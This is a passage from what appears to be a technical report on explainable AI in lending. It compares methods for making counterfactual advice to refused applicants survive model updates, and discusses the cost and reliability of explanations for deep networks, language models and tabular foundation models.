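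5. **Run the old counterfactuals and anchors through the new version.** For the applicant, two of the four counterfactuals still work under version 2 and one under version 3. Version 2 gets a perfect result in step 4, so this step cannot be left out.
6. **Test the new explanations and the new errors.** Run the feature-replacement test on the new version. Where the lender knows who repaid, compare error rates between groups as well.
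7. **Record the decision and archive the old version.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen set of tests after every change of model and documenting why the organisation accepted the update or went back to the previous version.

A new version that fails one of these checks can still be acceptable. Version 3 might predict repayment much better than version 1, and its new reasons would accurately explain its own decisions. But the checks would show the lender, before the release, which applicants are acting on advice that is about to stop working. The lender could then tell them or agree to honour the old terms.

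## Giving advice that still works after an update

Besides checking its old advice before each release, a lender can try to give advice that is less likely to fail. For example, the applicant's option of debt of 40 and 12 months since her last missed payment scores only 548 under version 2. If she cut her debt to 35 instead, she would score 570 under version 1 and 560.5 under version 2. For the advice to work under both versions, she would have to reduce her debt by five more points, which is two thousand on an income of 40 thousand.

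That may take little extra effort, because she has to wait six months for her payment history to improve anyway, and if she repays one thousand a month, her debt will be 35% of her income by then. But the lender doesn't know version 2 when it gives the advice. If the update turns out to be version 3 instead, debt of 35% and 12 months would score only 534, and she would need to cut her debt to 22%.

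### Which updates to prepare for

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, define the robustness of a counterfactual *x*′ as the probability that it still gets the desired decision from a changed model:

*R*(*x*′) = Pr[ *f* approves *x*′ ], where *f* is drawn at random from *Q*

*Q* is a probability distribution over the models that might replace the current one. Suppose the lender gives version 2 a 70% chance of coming next and version 3 a 30% chance. "Debt 35 and months 12" then has a robustness of 70%, and "debt 40 and months 12" has a robustness of zero. "Income 95" has a robustness of 100%, because both updates give more points for income. The 70% depends on the chances the lender assigned to the two versions, so a robustness figure means little without a description of *Q*.

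No advice can survive every possible update. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) proved in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* that for any model made of decision trees there is another one under which all the old counterfactuals fail. They add that a lender may not want its old advice to survive a drastic update, for example after a change in the economy. They aim for advice that survives small changes, which are common and can invalidate much of the old advice. When they removed one record from German credit data and retrained a set of boosted trees, about 27% of the counterfactuals from two standard methods stopped working.

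### Preparing for the worst change

An early method, ROAR, treats the update as an opponent. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for the advice *x*″ that solves:

min over *x*″, max over δ in Δ: ℓ(*M*_δ(*x*″), 1) + λ × *c*(*x*, *x*″)

Here *M*_δ is the model after a change δ in its weights, and Δ is the set of changes the lender wants to prepare for, such as every change of up to 0.1 in each weight. The term ℓ is large when the changed model is far from approving *x*″, *c* measures the burden of the advice on the person, and λ sets how much that burden matters. The program finds the change that most undermines the current advice, adjusts the advice for that change, and repeats these two steps until the result settles.

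This can be done by hand for version 1. Each weight can move up or down by as much as it changes in version 2, which is 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 1 for months, while the starting points and the penalty rule stay the same. With debt of 35 and 12 months, the worst combination takes off 20 points for income, 17.5 for debt and 12 for months, which would reduce her score from 570 to 520.5. Version 2 itself lowers her score by only 9.5 points, because its higher weight on income offsets most of the other two changes. To be safe against every combination, she would have to cut her debt to 19.

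ROAR is less reliable for neural networks, where it works on a linear surrogate instead of the model itself. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) reports that ROAR and a similar method had trouble finding valid advice for non-linear models, with success rates of around 5% in the worst case. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that ROAR's advice could require up to 30 times as much change as advice from the paper's own method. Both papers propose competitors to ROAR, so ROAR may have been tuned less carefully than the new methods.

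Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, certify that advice will still work after a bounded change in the model's weights. They replace each weight *w* with the interval from *w* − δ to *w* + δ and calculate the lowest output that any weights in those intervals could give. If the person would still be approved at that output, the advice holds for any change of up to δ in each weight. Their method, RNCE, builds its advice from real records in the data that pass this test, which also keeps the advice realistic. The certificate applies only if the model's architecture stays the same.

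### Sampling the changes

Checking every change exactly is slow for a large network. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in all cases. Their alternative, APΔS, changes all the weights at random within the allowed limits, many times over, and checks whether each changed model approves the advice. If all *n* of them do, the lender can have this much confidence that at least a share *R* of all such changes would leave the advice intact:

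confidence = 1 − *R*ⁿ

For *R* = 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, the method needs 1,378 samples. (The paper gives the share of changes that might still break the advice as 0.05, but it should be 0.005.)

An applicant has to improve less if the advice is guaranteed to work after nearly all model changes rather than all of them. The table shows the highest debt, in whole points, that would be low enough with an income of 40 and 12 months since a missed payment. The random model changes are equally likely to take any value within the limits set above.

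| What the advice has to survive | Highest debt that is enough |
| --- | --- |
| No update | 40 |
| Version 2, if the lender knew it in advance | 35 |
| 99.5% of random changes of up to the size in version 2 | 22 |
| Every change of up to that size | 19 |
| Version 3 | 22 |

A debt of 35 would still work after only about 71% of the random changes. A debt of 22 or 19 would also work under version 3, but only by luck. Version 3 adds 3 points per thousand of income and removes 120 starting points, and neither guarantee covers changes that large.

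Marzari and colleagues saw the same kind of luck in real data. They took 50 pieces of advice with worst-case certificates for each of four datasets, then retrained the networks on more data. On the credit data, the certificates covered changes of up to 0.05 in each weight, but retraining moved one weight by 1.28. All the advice still worked. They conclude that worst-case certificates are often stricter than necessary. But the certificates did not cover the actual updates, so they can't explain why the advice survived.

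### Looking at the neighbourhood

Dutta and colleagues avoid describing the update at all. Their method, RobX, looks at how the current model treats people close to the advised position, on the theory that retraining is most likely to change decisions where the model's output is low or erratic. It makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of the advice and calculates:

stability = average approval probability of the copies − their standard deviation

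If the advice's stability is below a chosen threshold τ, RobX moves the advice step by step towards a real approved borrower whose stability is high enough, and stops as soon as the advice's stability reaches τ.

Version 1 shows why this can work. "Debt 40 and months 12" is at the corner of the penalty region. A nearby copy with debt of 41 and 11 months scores 493, so the scores of nearby copies vary a lot. Near "debt 35 and months 12", a copy with debt of 36 and 11 months scores 563, because its debt is too low for the penalty. RobX would rank the second position higher without using any information about version 2.

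Dutta and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that the new model refuses the advice:

Pr(refusal) ≤ *V*² / (*V*² + (τ − 0.5)²)

*V* is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the new model's output for a real borrower. If *V* is 0.1 and τ is 0.8, the chance that the advice fails after the update is at most 10%. If τ is 0.6, it is at most 50%. The proof assumes that the new model's average output will be higher than the stability score, and nobody can know *V* before the update. The theorem also applies only when the advice is to match a real borrower in the data, but RobX usually stops somewhere between the original advice and that borrower.

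The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Dutta and colleagues trained boosted trees on half of HELOC, a dataset of US home equity credit lines, and retrained them on the other half. Only 29.5% of the counterfactuals from FOCUS, a method for finding the closest counterfactual, remained valid after retraining. All of them remained valid after RobX adjusted them, but the adjusted counterfactuals were about seven times as far from the applicant (1.52 instead of 0.21).

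A plain safety margin did nearly as well. When FOCUS had to reach an approval probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, 92.2% of its counterfactuals still worked after the update, at a distance of 0.59. Dutta and colleagues object that these counterfactuals look less like real borrowers and that the search sometimes finds nothing if the margin is too large. A lender that can accept a few failures might still prefer the margin, because applicants would have to change less than half as much.

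### Sampling retrained models

None of these methods tries out the thing that usually happens, which is that the lender trains a new model. BetaRCE does. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, ask the lender to list the changes it expects, such as new seeds, different training data or different settings. The method then works in four steps:

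1. Train a few dozen models, each with changes drawn at random from the list.
2. Count how many of them approve the advice.
3. Calculate a cautious lower estimate of the share of all such models that would approve it, allowing for the small sample.
4. If the estimate is too low, move the advice a little and go back to step 2.

The third step uses a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. Suppose the lender trains 32 models and wants to be 95% confident that at least 90% of possible models would approve. If all 32 approve, the lower estimate of that share is about 94% and the advice passes. If only 31 approve, the estimate falls to about 88%, so with this few models a single refusal is enough to reject the advice.

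The lender can reuse the same models for every applicant, and the method works for any type of model. The 90% guarantee covers only the kinds of change the lender sampled, so it no longer applies if the lender samples new seeds and then adds a feature for missed phone bills.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, object that BetaRCE has to query all its models at every step of the search. Their method, CROCE, uses the retrained models only once, to train a second model on where borrowers lie at each level of agreement among them. The lender can then choose a level of agreement for each applicant without further training. CROCE does not formally guarantee that even the current model will approve an applicant who follows the advice. The time saved may not matter much, since Kostrzewa and Zięba measured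 a typical BetaRCE search at 0.016 seconds once the models were trained.

The newest design uses a Bayesian model, which keeps a whole distribution of plausible weights instead of a single set. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, look for advice that the model approves with an average probability of at least 1 − δ and with little variation between plausible weights. They prove that after an update:

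new probability ≥ (1 − δ) − 2 × √(*K* / 2)

*K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of weights has moved. Advice that starts at 95% is certain to stay above 50% if *K* is at most 0.10125. This limit is stricter than necessary because the proof includes a factor of 2 that it doesn't need, given that a probability lies between 0 and 1. Without that factor, *K* could be as high as 0.405.

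Even so, the guarantee covers only very small updates. In their main test, Duell and Fan added 1% of the data at a time, retrained only the network's last layer and used a very low learning rate, which kept *K* below 0.0005. They say updates must be this small for the bound to be useful. A lender can't measure *K* until it has trained the new model, and by then it can test the old advice on that model. The bound would help mainly if the lender committed in advance to keeping its updates small.

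| Method | Updates covered | What it means if the advice passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROAR | Limited changes to the weights of a linear model | The search aimed for approval under the worst change, but there is no certificate |
| RNCE | Every change to the weights up to a set size, with the same architecture | All the changed models approve |
| APΔS | Random changes to the weights up to a set size, with the same architecture | Almost certainly, nearly all the changed models approve |
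| RobX | Retrained models that meet the theorem's two assumptions | The chance of refusal has an upper limit, if the advice matches a real borrower |
| BetaRCE | Models from the lender's own list of changes | Very probably, at least the chosen share of models approve |
| Duell and Fan | Updates that barely move the distribution of weights | The approval probability stays above a calculated minimum |

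### One test for every method

Each method's developers chose which updates to test it on, so their results can't be compared. Kostrzewa and Zięba ran six robust methods and two ordinary ones through the same test. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC), and every method gave advice for the same cases. For each network, they then created 200 changed models, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The methods had no access to these models when they produced their advice.

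They first measured how much each kind of change altered the networks' decisions on test data.

| Kind of change | Decisions that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Bootstrap: retraining on a random resample of the same records | 4.92% |
| Different network size or depth | 4.69% |
| New random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Wrong outcomes added to 1–10% of training records | 3.69% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
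| Extra training data | 2.18% |
| Removing 1–10% of training records | 1.87% |
| Small random changes to the weights | 0.95% |

The guarantees of RNCE and APΔS cover small changes to a model's weights, the kind of change that alters the fewest decisions. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's advice still worked after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting weights and 16% after a change of architecture. These results do not contradict the guarantee, which does not cover retraining, but at these rates a lender that relied on it for an ordinary update would mislead most of the people it advised.

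APΔS did much better on the credit data. The table gives the HELOC results, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Advice that survived | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain counterfactuals (Wachter and colleagues) | 52% | 0.435 |
| RBR, which prepares for shifts in the data | 67% | 0.487 |
| Nearest approved borrower | 83% | 0.858 |
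| ROAR | 93% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.367 |

The table overstates ROAR's performance because its survival rates exclude advice that would have failed even under the original model. That was 7% of ROAR's advice on HELOC and 27% on the wine data.

Kostrzewa and Zięba's conclusion that more robust advice requires larger changes holds near the top of the range, where going from APΔS's 95% survival rate to RobX's 100% takes 2.6 times as much change. But APΔS's advice was both closer than the plain counterfactuals and much more likely to survive. Advice that meets an extra requirement can't be closer than the closest possible advice, so the plain search must often have missed closer answers. The plain counterfactuals' 52% survival rate is therefore a fair warning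 about one common way of producing them, but a better search might have changed both that rate and their distance.

The size of model change that APΔS allows for may explain why it did so well on HELOC and so badly on breast cancer. The researchers estimated this size by making small updates with data they had set aside, which gave a limit of about 0.048 for HELOC, with 829 records, and about 0.0075 for breast cancer, with only 57. When they tried a much larger limit, based on the distance between the weights of separately retrained networks, APΔS found no advice for any of the cases they tried. Two networks can make almost the same decisions with very different weights, so a limit wide enough to include both also includes a great many useless networks.

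RNCE's advice survived 97.9% to 99.2% of the changes on average, depending on the dataset, although its certificate covers only a tiny range of weights. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute the high survival rates to how they retrained the models and warn that retraining differently could break much of the advice without contradicting the certificate. RobX was the most dependable method overall, with at least 99.4% of its advice surviving in every combination of dataset and kind of change.

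For a lender that expects to retrain its model, these results favour RobX or BetaRCE over a certificate about weights. The results come from neural networks with numerical features, and the researchers did not check whether a person could carry out the advice or how long it would take. A lender that has archived its old versions can get better evidence than any benchmark provides by generating advice for past applicants with one version and testing it on the versions that followed. This would show how much of the advice would still have worked after the lender's actual updates.

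### When many people follow the same advice

All these methods treat the update as independent of the advice. König and colleagues point out that if enough people follow the advice, they change the data the lender uses to train its next model, and the advice can then stop working. They call advice performatively valid if it still works after the model is retrained on data from people who followed it.

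Their main example is a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software job. In past data, good candidates often had a master's degree or were very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Advice to a rejected candidate based on this model might be to get the degree or to post code more often. A degree teaches people to program better, so future models will probably still favor it. But free tools can post trivial changes to GitHub every day. If many candidates use them, activity on the site will no longer indicate skill, the next model will give it no weight, and the candidates who posted more often will be rejected again.

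Some features are causes of what the model predicts, and others are effects of it. A degree helps make someone qualified, while GitHub activity results from being qualified. Similarly, a borrower who paid off a credit card with an unrecorded loan from a relative would lower the lender's debt figure but be no better able to repay.

Assuming there are no hidden common causes, König and colleagues prove that advice can defeat itself in only two ways:

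- The advice tells people to change an effect, such as GitHub activity.
- The decision or the advice depends on an effect, even if the advice is to change a cause.

The second is harder to see, and the paper gives an example in which getting a degree fails. Half of all candidates have a degree. Each candidate has a level of independence between 0 and 1 that the company can't observe, with every level equally likely. Candidates are qualified if their independence is above 0.55 without a degree, or above 0.45 with one. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only qualified people are.

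The model accepts people who are at least 50% likely to be qualified. It accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. The rejected people all have an independence of 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, only those above 0.45 become qualified, which is 18% of them, but the model can't distinguish them from other graduates. Suppose these new graduates make up 20 of every 100 people in the new training data. Of every 100 people, 60 are then graduates, and about 26 of those graduates (43%) are qualified. The new model therefore rejects every graduate, including those who never received any advice.

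### Advice that improves the person

Improvement-focused recourse recommends the least demanding action that gives the person a high enough probability of being qualified, or of repaying the loan, whereas ordinary causal recourse aims only to get the model's approval. In the example above, an adviser with the full equations would see that a degree leaves a rejected candidate with only an 18% chance of being qualified. If the required probability were 50%, improvement-focused recourse would not recommend the degree. An adviser that knew only average effects might still recommend it, because 55% of existing graduates are qualified.

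König and colleagues compared the three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on real college data, where the model admits students according to their predicted first-year grades. They simulated applicants who followed the advice, retrained the model on data in which a third of the people had done so, and checked whether the retrained model still accepted them. In the college setting, the acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80% under plain counterfactuals and causal recourse. The rate did not drop in any of the six settings under improvement-focused recourse.

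Improvement-focused recourse held up because the people who followed it actually became more qualified. The new model learned the same relationship between features and outcomes as the old one, so it still accepted them. The guarantee behind this covers fewer cases than the results do. It requires either that the hidden influences on a person are drawn afresh before the next application, as the weather on the day of a test would be, or that they enter the equations in a fairly simple way, for example by addition. In one of the settings that met neither condition, the relationship did shift, but in the applicants' favour.

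The size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen in real admissions. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so plain counterfactuals and causal recourse always recommended changing an effect. Each setting had only one cause and one effect, and no real students acted on the advice. Still, the experiment shows that advice can fail after an update even when nothing else has changed.

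Robust methods could partly account for this. A lender using BetaRCE could train the sample models on data that includes imaginary borrowers who had followed its advice. It would have to guess how many of them would repay, which requires the same causal knowledge as improvement-focused recourse. For the invented applicant, paying off debt out of her income probably does make her a safer borrower. Waiting for an old missed payment to fade from her record may not, although paying on time for another six months might.

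### Promises, expiry dates and notices

Robust advice puts the burden of the lender's model updates on the applicant. The lender could take on that burden itself by promising to approve anyone who follows its advice. Upadhyay and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" that a lender can honour its advice when the person applies again, but they try to achieve this through better advice, not a binding promise. Jiang and colleagues and Marzari and colleagues both warn in passing that a lender could be liable for conflicting statements if it refuses someone who did what it recommended. The explanation laws discussed earlier do not guarantee a future approval, so any liability would probably depend on how the lender worded its advice and on other areas of law.

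Dutta and colleagues considered keeping such a promise in a simple way, by storing all past advice and using the old decision for anyone who matches it. They objected that storing the advice would take a lot of space, and that two almost identical people could get different decisions because only one of them had received advice. The first objection is weak for a lender, which has to keep records of its refusals anyway and needs to add only a few numbers to each. The second is more serious, but the two people differ in a way that matters, since one of them changed her finances on the lender's advice.

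A promise costs the lender money only if the applicant really is a worse risk, as the new model predicts. Suppose a default costs four times the profit on a good loan, so the lender approves applicants with at least an 80% chance of repayment, and version 2's 548 points correspond to a 78% chance. Approving the applicant would then cost the lender an average of 0.22 × 4 − 0.78 × 1 = 0.10 times the profit on a good loan. If her chance of repayment had fallen to 50%, the cost would be 1.5 times that profit. Promises therefore cost little to keep after small updates but a lot after drastic ones, such as those that follow a recession. A lender could limit the risk by setting an end date or by making the promise void if the applicant's circumstances change in a major way.

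Another way to honour advice is to build it into the next model. Kostrzewa and colleagues describe an earlier method that adds previously issued counterfactuals to the training data, so that the new model learns to approve them. They object that this method changes how the model is trained and can't be used when another company runs the model. It could also train the model to predict that these borrowers will repay, before anyone knows whether they will.

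With an expiry date, the applicant would know how long she has. The date must leave enough time to follow the advice, as Stępka and colleagues say of robustness in general. "Debt 40 and months 12" takes at least six months, so it would be useless with a three-month limit. Some advice takes far longer. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) gives the example of a master's degree, which takes years to earn and affects salary only after a further delay. The paper proposes using trends to choose advice that should work at a stated future time. This is a forecast and doesn't commit the lender to anything. An expiry date is much more useful if the lender also promises not to change the terms before then.

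For a lender that tests its old advice before each release, the cheapest remedy is to write to everyone whose advice no longer works. Under version 2, the applicant would learn that she needs debt of 35 instead of 40. If she were still saving, she could adjust her plan. If she had already reached 40 and was about to apply, the notice would spare her a second refusal, but it would not make up for the effort she had wasted.

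No published trial appears to have tested any of these three remedies with real borrowers, so nobody knows how often keeping a promise would cost lenders money or whether people would act on a notice. A lender could combine all three by giving the applicant advice with a margin, promising to honour it for a year, and telling her if an update would change the terms after that.

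## Applying these methods to deep networks and language models

Every example so far has had three inputs, each of which means something to the applicant. A neural network may instead take in the pixels of a photograph or the words of a letter. It may also have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. SHAP, LIME, anchors and counterfactual searches can all work from queries alone, so a bigger model makes each query slower and more expensive but doesn't increase the number of queries needed. Having more inputs does increase that number, and explanations are harder to use when the inputs mean little on their own.

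### The cost of many inputs

An exact Shapley calculation queries the model once for every subset of the inputs. That takes 8 queries for version 1, 1,048,576 for a model with 20 features, and about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ for a 500-word application in which every word is an input. No computer could finish the last calculation, so a program has to estimate the values by sampling orderings of the words, which introduces some error.

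In version 1, debt contributes −100 points in half of all orders and −40 in the other half, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 30 points around the true share of −70. The average over *n* random orders therefore has a standard error of 30/√*n*, which is 15 points for 4 orders, 3 for 100 and 1 for 900. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) measured the same pattern with inputs in eight groups. Doubling the orders from 16 to 32 cut the average error from 0.473 to 0.337 on the paper's scale, almost exactly a factor of √2. Using 32 orders took about half as much work as computing the exact answer.

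Suppose the words of a 500-word application vary in their effect as much as debt does, and the lender accepts a standard error of 3 points. It then needs 100 orders. Each order takes 499 queries of its own, because the full text and the empty text are the same in every order. Grouping the words makes this much cheaper:

| Inputs | Possible subsets | Queries needed | Time at one second per query |
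| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 words | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 49,902 for 100 orders | 14 hours |
| 20 paragraphs | 1,048,576 | at most 1,902 for 100 orders | 32 minutes |
| 8 sections | 256 | 256 for the exact answer | 4 minutes |

With eight sections, the lender can learn that the employment history counted against the applicant, but not which sentence did. Grouping also avoids having to divide an interaction between inputs in the same group. If the lender treats debt and months as one input in version 1, that input gets −190 points, including the whole 60-point penalty. But whoever draws the group boundaries gains another way to influence the explanation.

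Using each order together with its reverse also helps. In version 1, one order gives debt −100 and its reverse gives −40, so a single pair produces the exact share. This works because version 1's only interaction involves two features. In a related result for Kernel SHAP, *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that sampling subsets in opposite pairs is equivalent to fitting a model that includes interactions between two inputs. In ordinary writing, though, the effect of a word can depend on many others.

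### Deleting words changes what the others mean

Suppose a language model scores a letter in which the applicant writes that she has "never missed" a payment. The score is 500 without either word, 500 with "never" alone, 440 with "missed" alone and 530 with both. The Shapley shares are +45 for "never" and −15 for "missed". They add up to the correct total of 30, but she would take the −15 to mean that she lost points for missed payments, when her letter gained points for saying she had none. The share for "missed" is negative because the calculation includes the 440, the score for a letter with the opposite meaning to hers.

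Most altered texts are unlike real ones because they leave out a random subset of the words, usually about half. Programs usually fill the gaps with a blank marker in text and with grey or blurred patches in images. As with implausible mixtures of two borrowers, the model's outputs for such inputs may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones. The filler also serves as a reference case, so changing it can change the explanation.

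Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, measured how much these interactions matter. One of their tasks used a small language model that classifies film reviews of 256 to 512 words as positive or negative. They blanked out random sets of words and checked how well an explanation predicted the model's output for each altered review. Their measure of fidelity is:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average output)

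An explanation gets 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. On version 1's eight scores, the Shapley shares get 0.91. The best explanation with one number per feature gets 0.96, and adding a number for the combination of debt and months raises that to 1.

For long texts, Butler and colleagues cite results below 0 for SHAP, meaning its shares predicted the outputs worse than the plain average did. The comparison is a little unfair, since Shapley shares have to add up to the output for the full text and are not chosen to minimise this error. But explanations fitted to minimise it, with one number per word, also stopped improving as the number of queries grew. ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees to the outputs and extracts the important combinations of words, was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than these on average, and needed about a tenth as many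 queries as its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025).

The method still uses many queries, up to 8 × *n* × log₂ *n* in the main comparison, or about 36,000 for a 500-word text. The explanations also needed around 200 terms, far too many for a letter to a refused applicant.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

The usual way to explain a network's output for an image is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced that output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image, and drew a new map at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that explains the network should change substantially in both tests.

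Maps based on plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using one of the network's last layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected their claim that these maps never change, because randomising the lowest layers distorts them.

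With integrated gradients, the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Version 1 helps to explain this. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the person's distance from the reference case. The applicant differs from P by 10 in income, 20 in debt and 18 in months, so even with random slopes of similar size, debt and months would usually get larger shares than income.

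The warning against judging a map by its appearance has held up better than the conclusions about particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the test images mostly showed a single object. A random network's map may highlight that object too, so the map can stay the same even if the method works. They built images from two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the correct picture for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

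Binder, Weber and colleagues found two more problems with the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). A map of pure noise does very well because it changes completely every time. Also, if the lower layers ignore part of an image, the output can't depend on that part however random the upper layers are, so an accurate map should stay partly the same. When the researchers blurred regions of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation also beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. They conclude that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods. Sarpong and Commey treat it as a minimum requirement, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

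Researchers still find methods that partly fail randomization tests. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, tested SmoothGrad on 40 images. Its maps had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the top layer was randomized, and 0.81 after the next block was randomized too. The paper concludes that much of each map reflects the image rather than what the classifier learned. A milder reading is plausible given Binder and colleagues' argument, because most of the trained network was still in place. The correlation was 0.26 when the whole network was randomized.

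Larger networks do not reliably produce better maps. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. They measured how well five kinds of map matched the regions that people had marked as relevant, and smaller networks often did as well as larger ones or better. This does not test fidelity directly, because if a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate map should highlight the label and would score poorly.

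### Language models that score loans and résumés

A language model with billions of parameters may still have few inputs. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters each. They gave the models 15 to 21 named features per case and asked for a probability in tasks predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They then used SHAP to explain 250 cases from each dataset.

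By the study's formula, the loan data required about 440 model calls per case, and the whole study required about 1.32 million. The true number may be nearly twice as high, because the formula counts each order once and the software runs it in both directions. Even with this many calls, the study sampled only four orders and used five typical records as the reference. Earlier tests of SHAP showed that using a few typical records can change the top reasons.

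The study compared SHAP's results for the language models with those for a standard boosted-tree model, but did not test SHAP's fidelity by changing the important features and checking the effect. The direction of a feature's effect matched for only 55% to 60% of features, and the feature rankings had little in common. This doesn't show that SHAP was wrong about the language models, which may have used the features differently. The language models also predicted loan repayment poorly, scoring between 0.59 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

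Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, tried to avoid making extra calls to the system being explained. By default, SHAP makes 500 calls for each decision and LIME makes 5,000. Their method makes none, because it uses decisions that the system has already made. It fits a formula that adds up one number for each feature value, and hides randomly chosen features during fitting so that the formula also works with partial information. Each number describes how much a guess about the system's decision should change once that value is known.

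Researchers applied Rule of Thumb to a commercial model that filtered résumés for an IT job, and to a language model that predicted the outcomes of court appeals. For the court cases, they compared the passages each method highlighted with those people had marked as important. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62, while random highlighting scored 0.47. These scores measure agreement with people, but a model can base its prediction on passages that no lawyer would choose.

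The method is also poorly suited to explaining a refusal. Like conditional Shapley values, it can assign importance to a phone brand that the model doesn't use. For a feature table like version 1's, it would give "6 months since a missed payment" the same number for everyone, even though the penalty also depends on debt.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) estimated how a language model weighs freelancers' attributes by fitting a linear formula to its average scores. A skill far from the one required lowered the score by 0.7 points, and a close substitute lowered it by 0.3. These estimates have a similar limit, because they are averages and may not hold for any particular freelancer.

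In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) changed whole qualifications instead of deleting words. They prepared 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with known differences in qualifications, and had 15 experts review the job descriptions and pairs of résumés. Four language models then assessed the résumés in six formats. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order affected its choice, so an explanation of such a choice has to treat the order as an input.

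Every résumé altered this way reads like a real one, though the approach doesn't produce a full attribution. A lender could do the same for one applicant by replacing the sentence about her missed payment with one about paying on time and running the model again. Each test takes one query if the model's output isn't random.

### Models that learn from examples at run time

A tabular foundation model makes predictions about rows of data, such as loan applications, without separate training for each task. The lender gives the model past cases with their outcomes, and the model uses them to predict the outcome of a new case. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reports that one such model, TabPFN, learned to do this from more than 100 million artificial datasets. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) writes the prediction as *F*(*x*, *D*), a function of both the new case *x*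 and the past cases and outcomes *D*.

The examples are therefore part of the version, and replacing them can change an explanation even if every parameter stays the same. For a much simpler illustration, suppose a lender matches an applicant to past borrowers on only two facts, whether debt is above 40 and whether the last missed payment was less than 12 months ago. The lender then predicts repayment from the share of those borrowers who repaid.

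| Matching past borrowers | Repaid, first set of examples | Repaid, second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low debt, no recent missed payment | 90% | 90% |
| High debt only | 80% | 50% |
| Recent missed payment only | 60% | 80% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

With either set of examples, the model predicts a 30% chance of repayment for the applicant and 90% for a borrower without the debt or the missed payment. With the first set, the Shapley shares are −20 percentage points for the debt and −40 for the missed payment. With the second, they are −45 and −15. The main reason changes from the missed payment to the debt, although the applicant, the model and the prediction stay the same. A lender that uses such a model has to archive the examples used for each decision and treat any change to them as a model update.

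Tabular foundation models make some explanations easier to calculate. TabPFN can handle missing values, so a program can mark a feature as missing instead of inventing a value for it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses this to estimate conditional Shapley values.

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds Shapley value calculation into the model, so that each prediction comes with an attribution. *ExplainerPFN* aims to estimate feature importance without access to the model it explains. This could help an outsider, but it cannot distinguish between two models that gave the same recorded answers and would differ on other cases. When the lender refuses an application, it should check either kind of attribution with the feature-replacement test.

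### Models on a supplier's server

Many language models run only on a supplier's computers, and customers send text and receive text back. They therefore cannot use integrated gradients or other methods that need the model's internals. An investigator can train a surrogate model and explain that instead, but Rawal and colleagues show that the explanation then depends on which surrogate the investigator trains.

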